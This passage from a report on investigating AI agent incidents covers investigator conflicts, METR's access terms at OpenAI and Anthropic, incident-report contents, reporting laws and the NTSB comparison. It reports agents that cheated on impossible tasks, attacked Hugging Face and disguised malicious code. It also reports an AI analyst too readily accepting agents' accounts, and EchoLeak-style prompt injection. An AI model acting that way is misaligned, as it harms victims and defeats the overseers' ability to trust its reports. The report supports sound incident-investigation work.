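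Once a program has confirmed that the quotations are genuine, people can check the cited steps quickly. This should catch most invented evidence. It can also catch a softened description if the person reads the steps around the citation. Someone who compared the malicious code with its harmless-sounding title, for example, would probably have noticed the mismatch. But checking citations can't reveal an incident that the AI analyst never mentioned. To find those, people need to read a random sample of the material the AI judged unimportant.

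Investigators can also test an analysis against facts they already know, although those facts may come from the easiest parts of the record. Wijk and colleagues tested their method for estimating the times of actions, which analysis agents had helped to develop, by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each one. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered parts of the record where the method had other known times nearby to work from.

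When time is limited, people should first check findings that would clear an agent of serious misconduct. In both the METR inquiry and the Mythos 5 test, the AI analyst too readily accepted the agent's own view of what it had done.

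## Who should investigate, and with what access?

GPT-5.6 Sol helped analyse an incident in which other copies of Sol took part. Human investigators have a similar problem, because the organisations with the best evidence usually had some part in what went wrong.

| Investigator | What it can see | What it has reason to play down |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Transcripts with full reasoning, the model, its training, the staff | Poor supervision, or a fault in a model it sells |
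| The victim | Its own systems and anything the agent left behind | Weak security and harm to its customers |
| An invited outsider | Whatever the host agrees to share | Findings that could cost it the next invitation |
| A public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Its own mistakes in supervision or testing |

Anthropic's first account of the Claude incidents fits the first row, since an operational failure is easier to fix than a misaligned model. But Anthropic itself later withdrew that account and has published the full transcript of the PyPI run so that others can check its analysis.

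A public body can also have a stake in the outcome. AISI had written the faulty instructions for its own tests, so it had some reason to blame the model, while Anthropic had some reason to blame the test. Their replays of the same run agreed, which is more convincing than either result alone.

People with no special access can sometimes establish what an agent did. An outsider called Boyd identified the malicious package from the PyPI incident as "mlflow-ui", and the journalist Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that this was correct. But nobody could have learned from the package why Mythos 5 uploaded it.

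### The terms at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer seven questions about a period chosen by OpenAI, 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and remedies.

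The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. They could request material beyond the transcripts OpenAI had first selected, but could not search its systems themselves. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and had barred even its own researchers from using it.

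OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company contained more than a hundred. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

*METR DFIR Role*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that the inquiry was not a forensic investigation ("DFIR" stands for digital forensics and incident response). It objects that OpenAI supplied the premises, the evidence, the computing credits and the AI analyst, and that no second examiner can repeat the work. It also complains that the inquiry focused on the agents and treated the flawed benchmark as background.

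Some of this criticism is unfair. The investigators tested OpenAI's selection of transcripts and got a much better one, and their finding about the agents' motive contradicted what both companies had said in July. But the criticism about repeatability is right, because the investigators had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and outsiders cannot examine the full transcripts or the main model.

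The free credits are probably a smaller problem than the need for future access. METR says it runs on donations, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry. However, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The investigators could still establish how the agents organised the attack and what reasons they gave for joining it, because the final set of transcripts covered most of the relevant activity. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

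Not having the main model most limits what the investigators can conclude about intent. They could not test it with edited replays, as Anthropic did with its own models, so the finding about motive rests on what the agents wrote and did.

### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with METR is broader. It covers all four Claude incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with the investigators. The first term is eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR does not appear to have published a report on these incidents by early December.

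The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a wider arrangement, in which a METR team has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. It is also discussing an evaluation role inside Anthropic with Hugging Face, a victim of another developer's agents.

According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

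METR has since published two other assessments of Anthropic, and neither is an incident inquiry. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that did include a veto, though Anthropic redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

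Readers of that assessment can see where evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. Cotra also notes that companies rarely make claims about risk in a form an auditor could verify, and that methods for testing such claims are not settled.

Gyges (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. The October terms partly address the worry about censorship, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

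### What METR wants

METR published its own proposal for such inquiries the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

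The first part of an investigation would establish what happened, including whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second would look for the root cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the planned fix would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so investigators could first do a narrower one and publish the basic facts.

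| Access METR proposes | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data, for the deepest inquiries | Outside the agreed scope |

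The OpenAI inquiry therefore covered much of the first part and almost none of the second. It found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, but it did not establish why these models responded by attacking another company.

### What an incident report should contain

Ezell and colleagues offer a more detailed plan for finding causes. They divide their three groups of causes further:

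| Group | Where to look |
|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the code around the model |
| Contextual factors | The definition of the task, the tools, the available information |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action |

A cognitive error here means a visible flaw in what the agent did or wrote. The term does not imply a human-like mind. The four kinds follow the order in which an agent acts. In the shop's run, overlooking a warning that was still in the context window would have been an error of observation. Trusting the subagent's one-line answer looks more like an error of understanding.

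The researchers recommend that every incident report include:

- the exact model and system version, with links to public documentation and any settings that are not sensitive
- the relevant parts of the activity logs, with personal information removed
- each tool's version, what it let the agent do, what information it gave access to, and whether it required credentials.

Developers should keep additional records for investigators who ask, including a log of changes to the model's training and surrounding code, the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, and how the agent obtained access. For serious incidents, investigators may also need to work on the developer's premises or query the original model through a special interface.

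Ezell and colleagues lacked this material when they examined EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant disclose confidential data. From the public record, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the instructions from a real user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Each failure would need a different fix. Public incident databases seldom help, because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which rarely include an agent's reasoning.

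The framework does not settle who should receive this information, or when. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the scope of mandatory reporting and the contents of each stage of a report as unresolved. The Hugging Face case suggests that a first report should concentrate on identifiers that other victims can search for, and leave the explanation for later. Matching credentials and server names connected the two companies' inquiries within a day, while the account of motive changed a month later.

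### Legal duties to report

Laws adopted by the end of 2025 require some reports, but they fit agent incidents poorly. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to investigate serious incidents and report them to national authorities, usually within 15 days. Until they have told the authorities, providers must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The European Commission issued draft guidance on these duties in September 2025. An unreleased research model in an internal test, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, would probably fall outside Article 73.

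The Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports were to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to use.

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no report that the Hugging Face intrusion injured anyone. The law also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.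 New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit. These deadlines help only if the developer recognises the incident. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

### The comparison with air accidents

Critics often want a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. Under international rules, the sole purpose of such investigations is to prevent further accidents, and courts or regulators deal with blame and liability separately. Lawyers cannot use NTSB reports as evidence in US civil suits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines provide technical experts, but the agency controls the evidence and writes the conclusions. flyingpenguin contrasts this with METR's inquiry, in which the company under investigation selected the first records and commented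 on the report's tone.

It would be useful to keep safety investigations separate from decisions about blame for AI incidents too. For example, the on-call staff at OpenAI who let a test continue on 27 June may speak more freely to an investigator who can't discipline them or help someone sue them. The model needs no such protection, and its statements would need checking in any case.

Unlike an airliner crash, an AI incident can go unnoticed. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts, months after at least one of them occurred. An agency that waited for visible damage would miss many cases, so it would need the power to order searches as well as to examine known incidents. Aircraft also carry recorders built to a common standard, while agents' logs vary from one harness to another and may omit the model's input. Air-accident investigators can compare a flight with established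 rules for aircraft and crews, but researchers still disagree about how to test what a model intends.

Publishing the evidence is also harder, because details of how a developer trained its model could help competitors build more capable systems. Even an independent agency would have to keep some of its evidence secret, but it could at least decide what to withhold instead of leaving that to the company.

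If somebody has preserved the model involved in an incident, investigators can rerun it from any point in its transcript. This is an advantage over aviation investigations, which can't repeat the last hour of a flight with a pilot who has died. OpenAI said it had encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that a copy still exists. A public authority with the right powers could require OpenAI to keep that copy and allow replays on an isolated system.
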